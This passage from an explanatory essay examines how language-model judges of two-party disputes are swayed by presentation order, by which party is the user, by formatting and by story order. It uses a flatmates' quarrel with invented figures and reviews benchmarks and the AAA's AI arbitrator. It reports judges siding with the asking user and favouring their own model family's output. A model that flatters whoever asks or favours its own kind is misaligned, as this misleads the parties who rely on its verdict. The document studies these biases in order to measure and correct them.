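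All three models favoured complainants too often. In at least one version of the test, Mistral 7B found for the complainant in all but two disputes. In the best-performing version, Llama 3 8B identified only 31% of the respondents who had won. Its accuracy was 72%, compared with 67% for always choosing the complainant. These figures imply that it found for the complainant in about 85% of disputes.

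Both sides' arguments appeared in the same format, much as in Pennington and Hastie's matched conditions, so the lean probably doesn't come from one side being in story order and the other in witness order. It might come from presentation order, because the prompt always put the complainant's arguments first and the researchers didn't test the reverse. But they reported no similar lean in 104 car insurance disputes that used the same template, with the insurer first.

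The models may also have learned from their training data that complainants usually win. Many respondents lose the domain name because they never reply. Pawar and colleagues excluded those cases, so a model that relied on the usual outcome would favour complainants too much in the remaining disputes. Matching the format of the two accounts can't correct this bias.

Putting the accounts into a common format can introduce new errors. The researchers used language models to write the summaries, and one summary wrongly listed a driver's claim to have a valid licence among the insurer's arguments. The judge model then rated the argument as weak, which counted against the insurer.

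Some of the models' ratings look like coherence shifts. In a dispute over a stolen vehicle, GPT-4o mini found for the owner. It rated all five of the owner's arguments as strong and three of the insurer's four as weak. The only insurer's argument it didn't rate as weak was an admission of negligence that hurt the insurer's case. In another dispute, over a flooded car, GPT-4o mini and Mistral reached opposite verdicts and gave opposite ratings to one of the insurer's arguments.

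A judge that rated each argument fairly and then added up the ratings could produce the same pattern. Holyoak and Simon could detect a shift because they knew how students had rated similar claims before reading the case. Pawar and colleagues had no such baseline because the models rated the arguments and chose the stronger party in the same response.

### The missing test of story order

A direct test would repeat Pennington and Hastie's experiment with a judge model, using the same statements in story order and witness order for each side. Nobody seems to have published one. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did something similar when they rewrote Reddit posts to change the telling but keep the main conflict, though they mostly varied the point of view rather than the order of events.

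In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open-weight models Reddit posts about personal conflicts, divided into segments, with the poster sounding neutral, apologetic or defensive. The poster's tone changed how the models replied more than their final verdicts. For example, defensive posters got more sympathy and apologetic ones more reassurance. The models also favoured a simulated user more when they discussed the conflict with that user than when they only observed the same evidence.

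This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a model can respond to a poster's tone without changing its verdict. But every version told the events in narrative order and came from only one party. The models were also fairly old and small, with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

Story order might matter less for models than for people, because a scrambled account shouldn't strain a model's memory as it would a listener's. But it might also matter more, because a model reads the account in the order it is given. If B's account opens with "A never told him", the model encodes those words before B has mentioned the burn or the promise, and must make the connection later.

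## How to test and correct a two-party judge

To find out which biases a judge model has, a tester can run the user, order and retelling tests together. In the flatmates' dispute, that means four choices:

1. whether A or B is the user
2. whether A's or B's account comes first
3. whether A's account runs in chronological order
4. whether B's account runs in chronological order

Combining all four two-way choices gives 16 prompts per dispute. The closest published test, in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, combined the first two choices, for 240 prompts across 60 disputes, but didn't vary how each side told its story. Adding a third setting for the user, in which neither party is asking, would raise the total to 24 prompts per dispute. Without it, a tester can measure the gap between A asking and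 B asking but can't tell whether the label helps both flatmates or only one.

Only the words under test should change. If both accounts refer to the flatmates by name, one sentence ("I am A" or "I am B") is enough to switch the user. Other changes to the prompt can distort the result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answer and records whether the model changes it. Moving one instruction from the challenge to the original question reversed the measured difference between two models. A tester who moved instructions while switching the user might see a similar reversal and wrongly attribute it to the switch of user.

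Each prompt also needs many runs, since the same prompt can produce different answers. A single run is enough to get the model's chance of choosing A if the model answers in one word and its provider reveals the probability of each possible word. Christian and Mazor measured their models this way.

### A worked example

Suppose the tester starts with the flatmates' original accounts and estimates A's chance of winning for each combination of user and order. The figures in this example are invented.

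| | A's account first | B's account first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the user | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| B is the user | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

user effect = 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30

advantage of coming second = 0.65 − 0.55 = 0.10

The user effect is 0.30 in both orders, so the two biases add up. If it were 0.20 in one order and 0.40 in the other, being the user would help more in one position, and the tester would need to report the two figures separately.

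The flip rate would not reveal the order effect here because, with A as the user, swapping the order of the accounts changes the winner in 38% of trials, and rerunning the same prompt changes it in 37%.

Detecting small effects takes many runs. With 20 independent runs of each of the four prompts, both effects have a standard error of about 0.10. The user effect would be three times its standard error, but the order effect would be indistinguishable from chance. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error falls to about 0.05, and the order effect would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. All of these runs cover the same dispute, so assessing the judge in general would take a range of disputes.

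### What averaging over order leaves in place

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge both orders and average the results. In the example, this gives A an average chance of 0.75 when A asks and 0.45 when B asks. If the verdict goes to the flatmate with the higher average, whoever asks still wins, even after this correction.

Now suppose B retells the same facts chronologically, and A's chances fall by 0.15 in every combination:

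| | A's account first | B's account first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the user | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| B is the user | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

A's overall average has dropped from 0.60 to 0.45, so B is now the more likely winner. But the advantage of coming second is still 0.10. A tester who only swapped the order of the accounts would measure the same advantage before and after the retelling, because each swap compares two prompts that contain the same version of B's account.

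Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found this kind of bias in five judge models. The test used pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. A style score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always prefers markdown. Averaged over position, the scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

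Formatting can make an answer easier to read, so some preference for it may be reasonable. But on 30 of these pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

Tone can have a similar effect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports that judge models penalised an emotional tone even when the emotional answer was better. If that carries over to disputes, an upset flatmate would be at a disadvantage whichever account the model read first.

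A judge may also favour text by a related model. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of coding sessions, one by each model. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. In 18%, each preferred its own family's session, and in 5%, each preferred the other's. If A asks ChatGPT to draft A's account and then to judge the dispute, A might gain an advantage that swapping the accounts can't remove, though nobody seems to have tested this with quarrels.

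### Separating a preference from an order effect

*AgentLens*, a benchmark for AI coding assistants, includes a simple way to separate a judge's stable preference from its reaction to order. Let *s*(A, B) be the advantage the judge gives to whichever side comes second when A comes first, and *s*(B, A) the same quantity when B comes first:

effect = [*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, A)] / 2

residual = [*s*(A, B) + *s*(B, A)] / 2

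When a judge's scores depend only on content, the two orders get equal and opposite scores, so the residual is zero. The effect is zero if the scores depend only on position, since both orders then get the same score.

In the first version of the flatmates' example, when A is the user and A's account comes first, A wins 70% of the time and B wins 30%. The second account's advantage is therefore 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. When B's account comes first instead, A wins 80% of the time and B wins 20%, so the second account's advantage is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60.

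effect = (−0.40 − 0.60) / 2 = −0.50

residual = (−0.40 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.10

The negative effect means the judge prefers A. If B is the user instead, the residual is still 0.10, but the effect becomes +0.10, so the judge prefers B. The "effect" is therefore stable only against changes in order. It combines the merits with the user label, how the account is told, and anything else that moves with the account.

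Podivilov and colleagues applied the formulas to two pairs of coding agents, on five measures of quality. For Claude Opus 4.7 against the weaker Haiku 4.5, the effects ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 in Opus's favour, and no residual exceeded 0.03. For two sets of sessions from the same model, GLM-5.1, the largest residual was 0.04. They rightly say this doesn't prove that position bias is absent. The scores are also averages over many tasks, so biases in opposite directions on different tasks could cancel out.

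Before comparing two sessions, their judge also received a separate written review of each one, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't get, and used the reviews as its main evidence. Podivilov and colleagues say that this reduces position bias, which is plausible, but they didn't run their order test on a judge without the reviews.

*The Format is the Filter* (2026) makes the same split with a five-step scale, from −2 ("B much better") to 2 ("A much better"), and warns that the ends of the scale can distort the results. Suppose a judge's real preference for a side is 1.8 and its lean toward the first position is 0.6. Its score should be 2.4 when that side comes first and −1.2 when it comes second. Since the scale stops at 2, the 2.4 is recorded as 2, and the formula gives a preference of 1.6 and a lean of 0.4, both too small.

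The same paper also shows why a tester shouldn't measure position bias with two copies of one text. A DeepSeek judge called a tie in 95.8% of 4,000 such comparisons, but leaned toward the second position by 0.33 of a step when the texts differed. Soumik found almost no position bias in the five judges (0.04 or less), but those comparisons used identical answers and allowed ties. They may therefore have missed a lean that appears when a judge has to choose between different texts.

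### Statistical correction

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate each judge's order bias, *b*, as part of a statistical model. Much like Zhang and colleagues, they treat the log odds that a text wins as the judge's underlying score for that text minus the underlying score for the other, plus *b* if the text comes first or minus *b* if it comes second.

Once the order term *b* has been estimated, removing it from the model gives the judge's preference without the effect of order. This is different from averaging the probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the difference in scores and *b* are both 2. The higher-scoring text wins 98% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second, an average of 74%. Without the order term, it would win 88% of the time.

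For a single dispute, the choice between averaging and correction hardly matters. Under this model, both always favour the same side, though averaging misstates how strongly. In the flatmates' example, with A as the user, both give A about 0.75. The choice matters more when someone combines many results into a ranking, because the averages do not correspond to one consistent set of scores.

Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judge models on three public sets of chatbot answers, showing each pair of answers in both orders. They then simulated badly designed data by taking only 5% of the comparisons in the reversed order. A method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while *DIAL* remained stable, even after they added eight artificial judges that chose by position alone.

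The second part of *DIAL* uses a limited number of human judgments to correct differences between the models' preferences and people's. Developers could collect human verdicts on a set of disputes and use them in a similar way, for instance to detect a bias toward complainants. But human verdicts can also have order and story effects, so matching them wouldn't guarantee impartiality.

The method is also designed for items that are compared with each other repeatedly, such as chatbots on a leaderboard. If enough comparisons overlap, it can sometimes estimate the order bias even when every pair appears in only one order. The flatmates' two accounts are compared only with each other, so the judge has to see them in both orders. Like Zhang and colleagues' method, *DIAL* would miss a lean that changes from dispute to dispute.

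### Judging both orders and declaring ties

Judging in both orders doubles the number of model calls, which matters little for one dispute but adds up in a benchmark with thousands of comparisons. Ayyagari suggests reducing the number of calls by swapping the order of only a few closely matched pairs. Rerunning the same prompt may not be a reliable way to choose those pairs, though, because a judge can be very consistent on reruns and still change its verdict with the order, as Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to.

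Swapping the order of the two sides may be less necessary with the newest judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found position bias in all eight typed decision models it tested (judges that give a verdict without an explanation), but in none of its 2026 language models. Developers should still check, given the flip rates that Zarei and colleagues found in models such as GPT-5 mini.

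A common rule is to accept a verdict only if both orders agree and otherwise declare a tie. In the flatmates' example, one run in each order would give these results:

| | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is the user | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| B is the user | 20% | 50% | 30% |

The rule prevents order alone from deciding the winner, but it does not remove the user effect. Many of the ties it produces would also reflect random variation between runs rather than order, because two runs in the same order would disagree almost as often as two runs in opposite orders. Averaging several runs in each order keeps more information, since it distinguishes a judge that slightly favours A from one that is evenly split.

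Soumik tested the tie rule on 400 pairs of chatbot answers with human verdicts. The rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the human verdicts were ties, so calling more ties could raise agreement even if the judge got no better at choosing winners.

Combining the rule with step-by-step reasoning and a scoring guide worked better, with gains of 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reasoning alone, in a single order, improved Claude's score by 7.3 points, so most of Claude's gain can't be attributed to the swap.

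Ties, like abstentions, can make a judge look better than it is, because a judge that called every dispute a tie would be perfectly consistent. Zarei and colleagues therefore also report winner coverage, the share of pairs in which the judge names the same winner in both orders.

A and B also need to know that a tie means the two orders produced different verdicts, or they may mistake it for a ruling that they should split the £600.

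### Hiding who the user is

Neutral names remove the user effect by hiding which flatmate is asking. A could call the flatmates "Alex" and "Sam", describe both in the third person and ask which should pay. A would have to do some rewriting, but this method needs only one model call.

The rewriting has to be thorough. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 send questions to a fresh copy of itself in scenarios where an applicant's race and gender were not supposed to matter. The copy could judge without that information only if GPT-4.1 left it out, but 18% to 33% of the questions still contained gendered pronouns, depending on the instructions. In a quarrel, a stray "my flatmate" would reveal just as easily that A is the one writing, and a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations might too.

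Putting the neutral version in a new conversation also matters. In one condition, the model first saw the full scenario and then a version without race or gender, which it had to judge as though it had never seen the first. This removed any significant preference by race or gender, but it moved the answers further from those of a model that had never seen that information. The average gap in log odds grew from 3.85 to 7.25 for GPT-4.1 and from 1.34 to 3.81 for Qwen2.5-7B. If A has already complained to the chatbot about B, asking it in the same conversation to forget who is who may produce a different error.

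When Christian and Mazor showed each model the answer of a copy of itself that didn't know which party was the user, side-taking fell sharply. In a minority of cases, the model still overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour, so it would be safer for A to treat the blind verdict as final than to ask a model that knows who A is for a second opinion.

Neutral names can't hide a one-sided choice of facts. If A describes Alex's side in detail and Sam's in two grudging sentences, the model may still infer who is asking.

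### Making the accounts comparable

Putting both accounts into the same chronological format should reduce any advantage either flatmate gains from how they arranged the facts. Each version could cover the burn, B telling A, the promise, the landlord's charge and the cost of an earlier repair, at similar length and with the same formatting. Soumik's style results support matching the formatting. Mock jurors convicted at similar rates when both sides used story order and when neither did, which supports matching the order of events.

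Whoever rewrites the accounts gains a lot of influence. The heading "The damage" frames the dispute differently from "The broken promise", and a language model may drop facts or assign them to the wrong side. Each flatmate should therefore approve the rewrite of their own account.

A tester could go further and alternate the two sides point by point. Soumik mentions a related technique, split-and-merge calibration, which other researchers developed to reduce position effects in judge models. If the same flatmate speaks first on every point, the other always has the last word. Reversing the order on each new point evens this out:

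point 1: A, then B

point 2: B, then A

Each flatmate now has the same average position, but A both opens and closes, so the reverse order, with B opening and closing, is still worth running. In a mock trial, alternating the two sides' evidence gave results between those from presenting all of one side's evidence first and all of the other's first, but alternating breaks up each side's story. It works only when both accounts address the same points, and the flatmates' accounts mostly don't. A writes about the pan and B about the promise, so deciding that both belong in the dispute is part of judging it.

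### Scoring each account separately

A judge that sees only one account at a time can't favour the one that comes first. It could score each flatmate's account from 0 to 10 in a separate conversation, and the higher score would win. This takes two calls, the same as judging both accounts together and then again with their order swapped.

The drawback of separate scoring is that the model again sees only one side at a time, so A's account may get a high score despite leaving out the promise. Adding a list of agreed facts to both prompts would help, if A and B can agree on one.

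*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) compared separate and paired judging by five models on about 900 questions that divide people, including 100 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. For each question, a copy of the model wrote up to 100 words in support of each answer. The judge then either scored the two texts separately or saw both together and chose a winner or a tie.

Paired judges generally called fewer ties than separate scoring produced and were less neutral than the same models were when answering the questions themselves. Radharapu and colleagues see this as a reason not to use paired judging where people disagree.

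That conclusion needs some caution because separate scoring counts as neutral whenever the two scores match, so a judge that gives 8 out of 10 to any articulate text will look impartial. Radharapu and colleagues noticed something like this in the judges' transcripts, where good reasoning and presentation on both sides often led to equal scores, whatever the position. When they replaced GPT-4o's texts with one-word answers, both sides got very low scores, and the judge looked extremely neutral. The flatmates could both score 8 for writing well, which wouldn't settle who should pay.

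As a compromise, a judge could follow the approach in *AgentLens* and first list the claims, evidence and gaps in each account separately, then compare the two lists with both accounts in view. This takes at least three model calls and might reduce order effects while keeping the promise visible in the final comparison.

### A right of reply

All of these remedies use only what the parties first wrote. If A has summarised B's side and left out the promise, rearranging the text won't restore it, but letting B read and answer A's account can. Once B has had the chance to respond, B's silence on a claim is also informative.

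Replies mostly burden the people involved, since B has to take part and a chatbot user may not want to spend the extra time. They also create a new order effect, because someone has the last word. The flatmates could write their replies at the same time, each responding only to the other's first account, and the tester could then swap the order of both the accounts and the replies.

Debates between models give some evidence that rebuttals help when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* seems less encouraging at first. In its debates, two copies of a model argued, rebutted each other and gave closing statements, and a third copy chose a winner or called a tie. The models were less neutral about moral dilemmas as judges than when they answered directly.

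But neutrality fell even further when paired judges saw two texts with no rebuttal, so the replies probably weren't the main cause. Radharapu and colleagues also conclude that the judges kept their initial position whichever models were debating. Their main evidence is that each judge declared a similar share of ties when the debaters changed. A judge could do that while changing its mind about who won, so this doesn't show that B's reply would make no difference.

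### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Some of these remedies are already in commercial use. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which provides private alternatives to court, announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) that its AI arbitrator was available for two-party construction disputes without live witnesses. The system now takes commercial cases too. Both parties have to opt in, and a human arbitrator issues the final award.

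According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, a case goes through these steps:

1. Each party submits a position statement with its arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
3. The AI produces an overview of the case, with both sides' positions, the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
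4. The AI summarises and then analyses the key issues, with the human arbitrator reviewing its work at each stage.
5. The AI drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues.

This process lets both parties speak for themselves and puts the events on a shared timeline. The main risk of a common format is that the AI drops or misattributes facts, and the parties can catch these errors. Neither party is a chatbot user asking "am I right?", so the model should be less likely to side with whoever is asking.

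The parties can check how the AI understood their submissions but not how it weighed them, because they never see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. The human arbitrator sees both, but would have trouble detecting an order effect from a single draft, because a well-argued draft for the claimant looks the same whether or not the respondent would have won if the two sides had been presented in the other order.

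In an article on oversight, also called *AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AAA says that it evaluates the system for reliability and potential bias, but it doesn't describe the method or give results. *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says that the AAA monitors performance continuously, but it gives no figures either. Neither the product page, the oversight article nor the AAA's October 2025 FAQ, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, reports an order test.

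The AAA may run such tests privately. A public test could run the system on closed cases, putting the claimant's submissions first in half of the runs and the respondent's first in the other half, and then compare the winners and amounts in the draft awards. Repeated runs in the same order would show how much the drafts vary by chance. The test matters more if the system always processes the claimant's documents first, because any position bias would then favour the same side in every case.
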